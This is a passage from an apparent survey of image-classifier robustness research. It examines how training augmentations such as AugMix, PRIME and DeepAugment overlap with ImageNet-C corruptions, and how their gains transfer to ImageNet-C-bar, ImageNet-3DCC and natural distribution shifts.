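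Modas and colleagues were stricter and left added noise out of PRIME altogether, arguing that most benchmarks disallow it. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, explicitly permit uniform noise. PRIME's colour distortions still make pictures look noisy.

AugMix left out the contrast operation but kept autocontrast and equalizing, which also change contrast. Its largest gain on ImageNet-C was on the contrast corruption. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues had the same problem when they combined Patch Gaussian with AutoAugment. They removed the contrast operation and an extra colour-changing step, but called the process imperfect because some of the many remaining operations could still be related to the corruptions.

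Rusak and colleagues suspected that another AugMix operation, posterizing, overlaps with a test corruption, because posterized images resemble JPEG-compressed ones. If so, the overlap doesn't seem to have helped much. AugMix reduced corruption error by 11 points on JPEG compression, slightly less than its average reduction of 12.2 points.

#### Choosing by benchmark score

The clearest example of this kind of overlap is the noise strength that Rusak and colleagues chose by comparing accuracies on ImageNet-C. In a milder case, Hendrycks and colleagues used a weaker form of style transfer for their stylized baseline after finding that it lowered mCE by 0.6 points. They also compared AugMix's settings by mCE, but the score hardly varied between them, so tuning on the benchmark could not have helped AugMix much.

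Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose Patch Gaussian's settings based on robustness to Gaussian noise, and argued that this prevented overfitting to the benchmark. The choice only partly guards against overfitting, because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions and, as they note, robustness to it correlates with a lower mCE.

Modas and colleagues set the strength of PRIME's distortions by eye, as high as they could while keeping the object recognisable. When they later varied the strength in short training runs, their choice was about the best on 100 ImageNet classes but about five times too strong on CIFAR-10. Tuning on CIFAR-10-C would presumably have avoided that. Hendrycks and colleagues say they neither carefully chose nor tuned DeepAugment's operations.

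An augmentation that fails to lower mCE is unlikely to appear in a paper on robustness, so published methods are partly selected for how well they suit this benchmark, even when researchers are careful.

### Shifted copies and motion blur

A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues shows why excluding the test corruptions from training may not be enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with one type of simple operation for altering images, and blended randomly altered copies of each image as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on.

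Networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifts, made far fewer errors than a network trained on clean pictures, but those trained with colour operations did no better than the clean-trained network. The geometric operations probably helped because a moving camera records an object at a series of neighbouring positions, which looks much like overlaid shifted copies.

AugMix's results on ImageNet-C fit this explanation. Its corruption error fell by 18 points on motion blur, but by only 10 to 14 points on the other three blurs.

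PRIME's augmentations can also resemble test corruptions. Modas and colleagues found that blending displaced copies of an image produces a result that looks identical to zoom blur, and that blending filtered copies with the original can imitate changes in brightness and contrast. They think this resemblance explains much of PRIME's improvement on particular corruptions.

### Minimal sample distance

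To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between augmentations and corruptions. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only cropping and flipping, and took the numbers in its last hidden layer as a description of each picture. The description of a distortion t is the average change it causes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here x is an image, t(x) is its distorted version, and f̂ maps an image to its hidden-layer activations. Two distortions are similar if they shift these activations in the same direction and by the same distance, regardless of how they change individual pixels.

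An augmentation method produces many different distortions, so there are several ways to compare it with a corruption. The obvious one is the distance between the two averages:

$$d_{\text{avg}}=\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{a}[f(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\Big\|$$

where a is a random distortion from the augmentation method and c a random instance of the corruption. Minimal sample distance (MSD) replaces the average augmentation with the nearest one in a finite random sample A:

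$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\Big\|$$

A hypothetical example with two features shows the difference. Suppose impulse noise moves images close to (10, 0) and motion blur moves them close to (0, 10). An augmentation that applies each half the time has an average of (5, 5), about 7 from impulse noise. If it applies impulse noise only 5% of the time and motion blur the rest, the average moves to (0.5, 9.5), more than 13 away. The MSD is close to zero in both cases because the sample contains some impulse noise.

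Mintun and colleagues ran this experiment with real networks, training them on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture shrank, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the error and the MSD stayed low until the share was almost zero. They argue that a small fraction of training images with the test distortion is enough because networks can learn from rare examples.

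Most of the images produced by broad augmentation methods such as AugMix may look nothing like a given corruption, but an occasional close match can still prepare the network for that corruption at test time.

### How well distance predicts error

In a larger test, Mintun and colleagues made an augmentation scheme from every subset of AugMix's nine basic operations (five geometric and four that change colours), giving 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on CIFAR-10-C, and calculated the scheme's MSD to each corruption from 100,000 sampled distortions. A full training run with AugMix samples about five million distortions, so it should include roughly 50 that are at least as close to the corruption as the nearest of the 100,000.

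They then ranked the schemes by distance and by error, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and among those 12 it ranged from 0.65 for snow to 0.90 for impulse noise. Calculating the distances with a different network gave similar but slightly weaker correlations.

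The three failures were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary pictures, so their feature space may represent it badly. The low figure for JPEG compression also gives little support to its suspected overlap with posterizing.

A correlation across subsets has a weakness, because a scheme with more operations is both more varied and more likely to come close to any given corruption. Variety alone could therefore produce some of the correlation. Two further results suggest that resemblance itself matters:

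- Adding horizontal shifts to a scheme brought it much closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise. Adding solarizing, which can insert bright pixels, did the reverse.
- Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 distortions from AugMix, ranked them by closeness to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. About 1,000 random distortions worked as well as full AugMix. Around 100 of the closest were enough to beat it, and with the closest ones the gain reached about one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones instead cost about five.

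The second result is the stronger evidence because the subsets all came from the same method and could be equally large. It isn't conclusive, since the most distant distortions may also be the most extreme, which could harm training for other reasons.

Part of the benefit may come simply from adjusting the network's normalisation statistics. Mintun and colleagues recalculated only these statistics on augmented images, without further training, in a network trained on ordinary images. The distance between the augmentations and the corruptions still predicted the network's error on the corruptions, though less well.

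#### Published methods

Mintun and colleagues also placed Patch Gaussian, AutoAugment and AugMix on the same plots, and all three mostly followed the trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to frosted-glass blur, probably because that blur shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so resembles noise. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur, partly because Mintun and colleagues kept its contrast and blurring operations to treat exact and approximate matches alike.

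The exception was AutoAugment on fog. Distance predicted fog errors fairly well across the 512 schemes but not for AutoAugment, so this measure of resemblance doesn't capture what makes AutoAugment effective in fog.

The main evidence for full-size ImageNet comes from Modas and colleagues, who measured the distance between corrupted photographs and their nearest augmented versions. Compared with the distance from the unaltered photograph, AugMix reduced the average distance by 31% and PRIME by 70%. The reductions in median distance were more similar, at 59% and 75%, so PRIME's advantage seems to come mostly from corruptions that are hard to imitate. Modas and colleagues suggest that PRIME scores better because its images are closer to the corrupted ones, but a comparison of two methods isn't enough to establish that.

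The evidence for DeepAugment is indirect. Calian and colleagues found weights that make DeepAugment's two networks imitate test corruptions, but they had to search for them, whereas DeepAugment perturbs the weights at random. Mintun and colleagues did not expect their measure of similarity between augmentations and corruptions to explain the gains from training on stylized images.

### Measuring overlap by training

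A different approach avoids feature spaces. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, count two corruptions as overlapping if training on one makes a network robust to the other. They define a network's robustness R to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is then

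$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

The subscript is the test corruption and the superscript is the training corruption, with "std" for a standard network. Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the test corruption. In an invented example, R on shot noise is 0.4 for a standard network, 0.9 after training on shot noise and 0.8 after training on Gaussian noise. The fraction is (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8, so training on Gaussian noise provides 80% of the benefit of training on shot noise. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.9, the overlap is the mean of the two, 0.85.

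Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes. Two architectures gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and all the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly with each other.

This affects how much can be concluded from an mCE. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation, which contributed most to the overlap, make up more than half of the benchmark, so a method that helps with damaged texture in general has that one improvement counted many times in the average. AugMix lowered the average corruption error by 15 points on these eight corruptions and by 8 on the other seven. DeepAugment lowered it by 22 and 10 points respectively, and adversarial noise training by 21 and 5.

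### How much the overlap matters

One defence of this overlap is that all learning generalises through similarity. A classifier recognises a new dog because it resembles dogs in the training set, and this isn't considered cheating. Mintun and colleagues accept much of this argument, and they present it as good news that a simple augmentation can protect against more complicated corruptions that resemble it. A network trained on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves does get better at recognising motion-blurred objects, but its score on motion blur is weak evidence about corruptions that don't resemble anything in its training.

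Laugros and colleagues define overlap to mean that training on one distortion helps with another. By that definition, every successful augmentation overlaps with the test, so pointing out the overlap is no criticism. MSD avoids this circularity because it uses a network trained only on ordinary images and doesn't take error rates under corruption into account. Its correlation with those error rates is therefore an empirical finding.

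Supporters of broad augmentation can argue that it is meant to cover many corruptions. Modas and colleagues say that augmentation should cover as much of the space of possible distortions as it can within a few training passes. The experiments above make this plausible, because dissimilar distortions do little harm as long as some similar ones remain. A broad method is therefore more likely than a narrow one to include something close to an unforeseen corruption. On this argument, AugMix's operations that resemble test corruptions are less of a concern than Patch Gaussian's noise. But researchers can check coverage only against corruptions they have thought of. Laugros and colleagues found two that did not overlap with any of the 15, a coloured border and a coloured square covering part of the picture, and three of the four robust networks they tested handled these worse than a standard network.

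Matching training augmentations to the test corruptions is legitimate when the conditions of use are known. A company whose cameras always produce the same kind of blur should train on that blur, and Vasiljevic and colleagues showed that this works well. Mintun and colleagues agree that in such cases the training distortions should match the expected ones as exactly as possible. The company doesn't need to show that its classifier also handles other corruptions, such as snow.

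ImageNet-C is meant to represent corruptions that researchers don't know in advance, so Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions into a validation set and a test set that look unlike each other. They consider the four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C unsuitable for validation because these resemble the main 15 too closely. Speckle noise, for example, is so similar to the test noises that training on it substantially raised accuracy on ImageNet-C in experiments by Rusak and colleagues.

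## Results on corruptions chosen to differ from the benchmark

If an augmentation method does well on ImageNet-C because its training images resemble the test corruptions, it should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C-bar, ten corruptions selected to be unlike the original 15. All the augmentation methods they tried still reduced error on the new set, but by less than on ImageNet-C. AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only 13%.

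### Building ImageNet-C-bar

The selection worked as follows:

1. Adapt 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour changes, noise and patterns that hide part of the picture. Give each one ten severities, all mild enough for people to recognise the object.
2. Combine these at random into 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities. Accept a candidate only if an ordinary network's average error on it is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
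3. Calculate how far each candidate is from ImageNet-C.
4. Rank the 30 corruptions by how much they add to this distance on average, and keep the top ten.

The distance in step 3 is

$$d=\mathbb{E}_{c\,\in\,\text{new}}\Big[\min_{c'\in\,\text{ImageNet-C}}\big\|\bar f(c)-\bar f(c')\big\|\Big]$$

where f̄(c) is the average change that a corruption c causes in a network's features. Because of the minimum, a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from every corruption in ImageNet-C. Minimal sample distance would be the wrong tool here, since it compares a corruption with a broad mixture of augmentations rather than with another corruption.

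Without the limit in step 2, the search would mostly pick the harshest distortions, which tend to move the features furthest. With it, the two benchmarks are about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50, which misclassifies 58.1% of ImageNet-C images and 57.7% of ImageNet-C-bar images. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before they saw any results for augmentation methods, so they could not pick corruptions that a particular method handles badly.

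The final set contains four kinds of noise (blue, brown, Perlin and plasma), single-frequency stripes, concentric waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and caustic refraction, which distorts the picture like light passing through water. A separate set for CIFAR-10 shares five of these and adds others, such as ripples and circular motion blur.

### How much of each gain remained

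The table shows average error in percent. The gain is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points. The last column is the gain on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the gain on ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | ImageNet-C gain | ImageNet-C-bar gain | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
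| Ordinary and stylized pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied, but on the new corruptions AugMix is more than four points better. Patch Gaussian also falls behind AutoAugment, which it beat by almost six points on ImageNet-C. The results on CIFAR-10 are similar, although the methods kept more of their gains there. AutoAugment kept 80%, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. Patch Gaussian also raised the CIFAR-10 error under chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates the colours, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

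Mintun and colleagues conclude that broad methods generalise better, and they count stylized training among these. This conclusion fits AugMix and DeepAugment well but stylized training less well, since stylized training kept a smaller share of its gain than adversarial noise training did. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylized training mostly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

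Mintun and colleagues checked whether ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder to improve on by testing five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. A small vision transformer had errors of 44.5% and 41.1%. Of the other three networks, two did better on the new set and one did equally well. All five kept at least 90% of their advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50, and three increased it. The control is imperfect because some of these networks also trained with augmentation, but it makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation.

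The shares for adversarial noise and DeepAugment are less certain than the others. For these methods, and for DeepAugment with AugMix, Mintun and colleagues used networks that the methods' inventors had trained with different settings, so the ordinary network in the table is not an exact baseline. When Modas and colleagues compared published networks with a standard public ResNet-50, DeepAugment kept 62% of its gain and AugMix 71%. The choice of baseline can therefore shift a share by several points. Patch Gaussian's low share does not have this problem, because Mintun and colleagues trained both that network and its baseline.

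### Two influential corruptions

An average over ten corruptions depends heavily on which ten are chosen. The table gives Mintun and colleagues' error rates, in percent, for four of the ten. The last column shows the gain on the eight corruptions other than blue noise and the checkerboard.

| Training | Blue noise | Checkerboard | Single frequency | Inverse sparkles | Gain without blue noise and checkerboard |
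|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6 | 49.4 | 79.0 | 76.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 54.8 | 43.8 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary and stylized pictures | 54.7 | 52.8 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 1.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 60.3 | 48.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 0.2 |
| AugMix | 43.2 | 46.1 | 67.4 | 76.4 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 35.8 | 56.9 | 63.7 | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepAugment | 41.7 | 53.9 | 50.9 | 74.7 | 5.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 34.9 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 74.3 | 7.6 |

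Without these two corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are hardly better than ordinary training. The ranking changes less than the gains do. AutoAugment drops from fifth place to last, and the other methods stay in the same order.

Blue noise probably should not have been in the set. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that it is conceptually similar to the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and suspect that their distance measure did not reflect this because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. Blue noise accounts for about 86% of the gain from adversarial noise training on ImageNet-C-bar and three quarters of the gain from Patch Gaussian. The shares in the previous table are therefore, if anything, too favorable to methods that train on noise.

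Inverse sparkles remain difficult for newer networks. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small vision transformers scored 18 to 19% on them at the highest severity, compared with 50 to 55% on blue noise. The researchers were testing a way to speed up transformers by processing fewer pieces of each image, not an augmentation method.

### Hidden parts of the picture

Stylized training, adversarial noise training and DeepAugment all raised the error on the checkerboard. They also did worse than ordinary training on the two corruptions that Laugros and colleagues had found not to overlap with ImageNet-C: a border 10 to 45 pixels wide, and a square of 50 to 120 pixels placed at random over the picture.

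An ordinary ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 53 on borders and 63 on squares. Stylized training raised these errors to 56 and 69, adversarial noise training to 58 and 71, and DeepAugment to 60 and 72. AugMix lowered the error on borders to 50 and left the error on squares at 63.

One reason may be that AugMix shifts and rotates pictures, which leaves empty areas at the edges. Mintun and colleagues offer this explanation for AutoAugment's good result on the checkerboard, and it would also fit AugMix. Noise and style transfer change how an object looks but don't hide parts of it, so training with them does little to prepare a network for images with missing parts.

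Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. This would prevent a benchmark from counting one kind of robustness many times. It would also give a rare corruption as much weight as a common one if the two didn't overlap.

### Corruptions that follow a scene's geometry

Few cameras produce checkerboards or concentric waves, so errors on them may matter little in practice. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, aimed for realism instead. ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Most of their 20 corruptions therefore take into account how far each part of the scene is from the camera. For fog, the new colour of a pixel x is

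$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where R is the original colour, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the thickness of the fog. Suppose β is 0.1 per metre. A dog 5 metres away then keeps 61% of its own colour, and a house 30 metres away keeps 5%. For blur caused by poor focus, the software divides the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to how far it is from the focus, and puts the layers back together. Other corruptions imitate a camera flash, shadows or faulty video transmission.

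ImageNet has no distance measurements, so Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate them. On scenes with known distances, a model's errors were similar whether the corruptions used the estimates or the true values, with a correlation of 0.79. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, contains 12 corruptions.

The results on ImageNet-3DCC agree with those on ImageNet-C-bar in two comparisons. Adversarial noise training beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two do about equally well on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps much less on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C. Adding AugMix lowered the error by 2.7 points on ImageNet-C-bar and 5.6 points on ImageNet-C.

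ImageNet-3DCC is a weaker test of unfamiliar corruptions, though, because it was designed for realism and many of its corruptions have a counterpart in ImageNet-C. Kar and colleagues found that a model's errors were almost as correlated between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional corruptions (0.30 on average) as among the two-dimensional ones (0.32).

Even so, training on the flat corruptions transferred poorly in another experiment, in which a network estimated the orientation of surfaces. It lowered the network's error by 10% on flat corruptions but by only 3% on three-dimensional ones. Adding three-dimensional blur and lighting to the training lowered the error on three-dimensional corruptions by a further 9%, but the test also included these distortions.

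### Later methods on the same sets

In tests by Modas and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME had an accuracy of 55.0% on ImageNet-C and 49.6% on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 39.2% and 40.0% for the standard network. PRIME's gain on ImageNet-C-bar was therefore 61% of its gain on ImageNet-C, about the same share as for DeepAugment. Its lead over AugMix shrank from 6.7 points on ImageNet-C to 3.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. On 100 ImageNet classes, PRIME's gain on ImageNet-C-bar was 45% of its gain on ImageNet-C.

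PRIME raised accuracy on plasma noise from 24.3% to 36.4%, while AugMix scored 23.1% and DeepAugment 26.5%. PRIME also had the best result on inverse sparkles, at 28.3%.

Siedel and colleagues tested many augmentations on smaller images. Each table cell shows the accuracy gain over their baseline in percentage points, first on the standard corruptions and then on the dissimilar ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
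|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 → 12.0 | 14.9 → 11.7 | 11.5 → 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 → 13.8 | 16.9 → 12.0 | 15.0 → 6.4 |
| Stylized synthetic pictures and TrivialAugment | 19.8 → 15.6 | 23.0 → 15.0 | 24.6 → 13.7 |
| Random erasing | 1.3 → 7.9 | 0.7 → 5.7 | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| MixUp and CutMix | 3.1 → 9.8 | 4.9 → 11.4 | 5.7 → 7.1 |

AugMix kept about four fifths of its gain on the CIFAR datasets but only a quarter on TinyImageNet. Noise again transferred poorly. Adding noise in patches to random erasing raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12 points on the standard corruptions and 3 on the dissimilar ones, even though Siedel and colleagues had left out every type of noise in either test.

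Random erasing and the combination of MixUp and CutMix show the opposite pattern on CIFAR, with much larger gains on the dissimilar corruptions. Random erasing blanks out rectangles, and the dissimilar CIFAR-10 corruptions include a checkerboard and lines. Its larger gains may therefore also come from overlap between augmentation and test corruptions, since corruptions that differ from ImageNet-C can still resemble some augmentations.

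In 2026 Yang and colleagues reported results for ResNet-50 on all three ImageNet benchmarks. The table shows how much each method lowered the mean corruption error compared with ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, without consistency loss | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| MixUp | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Modern recipe | 10.2 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
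| Their filter refinement alone | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

MixUp and the modern recipe, neither of which was designed around ImageNet-C, again gained more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. The filter refinement, which Yang and colleagues developed to improve corruption robustness, kept about a quarter of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar and less than half on ImageNet-3DCC. Unlike in the 2021 results, AugMix lost none of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar, but its gain on ImageNet-C was small and the training was shorter. The share of its gain that a method keeps can thus change considerably with the training recipe.

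### The case for held-out corruptions

The effect of removing just two corruptions from ImageNet-C-bar shows how little data an average over 10 or 15 corruption types provides. In ordinary image classification, researchers have often skipped a separate test set without much harm because their datasets are so large. ImageNet-C also contains millions of images, but more images do not make up for a lack of corruption types. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend using separate, dissimilar sets of corruptions for validation and testing.

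Both sets could use the same ImageNet validation images because they are meant to test new distortions rather than new photographs. Mintun and colleagues also advise against relying on a single average, because DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 31 points on single-frequency stripes but only about 2 points on inverse sparkles.

Once researchers compare methods on a public test set such as ImageNet-C-bar, they can start to choose methods that suit it, as they did with ImageNet-C. One remedy is to keep making new sets, such as LAION-C, a later collection of distortions for models trained on web images. Researchers can also repeat the selection procedure behind ImageNet-C-bar with other candidate corruptions, including ones that matter for a particular use. Mintun and colleagues give the example of glare, which a self-driving car could fail to handle despite a good score on the usual corruptions.

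## Transfer to natural distribution shifts

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC consist of photographs that an algorithm has altered. In use, models also encounter natural differences from the training set, such as new places, camera angles and drawing styles. Augmentation reduces errors substantially on drawings and other renditions, and somewhat on blurry photographs. It does little for clear photographs of unfamiliar places or of objects in unusual positions, unless researchers design it for that shift.

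### Effective and relative robustness

A network that makes fewer errors on ordinary images usually makes fewer errors on shifted ones too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures that separate robustness from this general improvement. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but they call the first more robust because it loses only 5 percentage points, compared with 14 for the second.

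Their main measure, effective robustness, compares a model with standard models of the same ordinary accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues took the two accuracies of 78 standard models and converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. They then plotted the converted accuracies against each other and fitted a straight line.

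Suppose, with invented numbers, that standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% reach 80%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, because it may lower both accuracies. The second measure, relative robustness, therefore compares a model f′ that used the method with the same model f without it:

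$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If the first model's standard version had scored 77% on shifted images, the first model's relative robustness would be 75 − 77 = −2 points. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

Adversarial training often fails this test. In one experiment, a video frame counted as correct only if the model classified both it and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of these videos, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the same set than a standard ResNet-50.

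### A study of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, 38 kinds of corruption and several adversarial attacks. The models included standard ones, 86 that used a method for improving robustness, such as data augmentation or adversarial training, and others trained on much more data.

For the non-standard models, they compared effective robustness to corruptions with effective robustness to natural shifts. The table gives the correlation for each of five test sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that robustness to corruptions perfectly predicts robustness to the natural shift, and 0 would mean that it doesn't predict it at all.

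| Test set | Contents | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects that paid workers photographed in prescribed poses, from prescribed viewpoints and against prescribed backgrounds | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |
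| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 0.35 |

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) concluded that robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts at most weakly, and that most current methods provide no robustness to natural shifts.

The low correlation on ImageNetV2 has a partly statistical explanation. Hardly any model had much effective robustness there, and the best result among the most accurate models was 2.1 points, which leaves little variation for corruption scores to predict. The shift may also be smaller than the fall in accuracy suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who found a statistical bias in the selection of ImageNetV2's images. Correcting for it reduces the fall from 11–14 points to an estimated 3.6.

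Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average across corruptions. For example, robustness to ImageNet-C's brightness corruption had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. However, models trained on brightness changes did not become noticeably more robust on ImageNetV2. Similarly, training on changes in colour saturation cut the loss of accuracy under altered saturation from 12 points to 1, but cut the loss on videos only from 19 to 18. Robustness to a corruption can therefore correlate with robustness to a natural shift even when training on that corruption does little to improve the latter.

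The only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied datasets, and it did not always work. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million other images scored −0.2. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of the ImageNet training set, from a half down to a thirty-second of its size. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so the number of images doesn't seem to affect it at that scale.

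### Renditions, blurry photographs, storefronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which tested it on the renditions in ImageNet-R and on three other new datasets.

The Real Blurry Images dataset contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, collected from Flickr by searching for an object's name together with the word "blurry". The table shows error rates in percent. The first column covers ordinary images from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and the last gives the average error on ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions.

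| Network and training | Ordinary images | ImageNet-R | Real blurry photographs | Synthetic blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 65 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 62 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 61 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 54 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 55 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 45 |
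| ResNet-152, standard | 6.8 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 58 |

Every augmentation reduced errors on both natural shifts, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix reduced them most. Noise helped least on renditions. The combination lowered the larger ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 47.9%.

Much of AugMix's gain on renditions comes from better recognition in general. A standard ResNet-101 matches AugMix's 7.1% error on ordinary images and has an error of 60.7% on ImageNet-R. AugMix's advantage over a model with the same accuracy on ordinary images is therefore about 2 points instead of 5. Better general recognition doesn't explain the gains from style transfer or the combination, because both slightly raised the error on ordinary images.

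The gains on synthetic blur also appeared on photographs with real blur, but they were smaller. The combination lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. AugMix beat a larger network, the standard ResNet-152, by 4 points on synthetic blur, but the two were level on real blur. The real-blur set has only 1,000 photographs, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

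The other two datasets have their own training sets. StreetView StoreFronts consists of shop fronts cropped from Google's street photographs, in 20 categories such as bakery and pharmacy. The training pictures come from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Each test set changes only the camera, the year or the country.

DeepFashion Remixed is a dataset of clothing images. Its eight shifted test sets change how large a garment appears, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. A picture can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the correct labels above the wrong ones. The table shows ResNet-50 results on both datasets.

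| Training | Storefronts, usual countries (error, %) | Storefronts, France (error, %) | Clothes, usual conditions (score) | Clothes, average of eight shifts (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |

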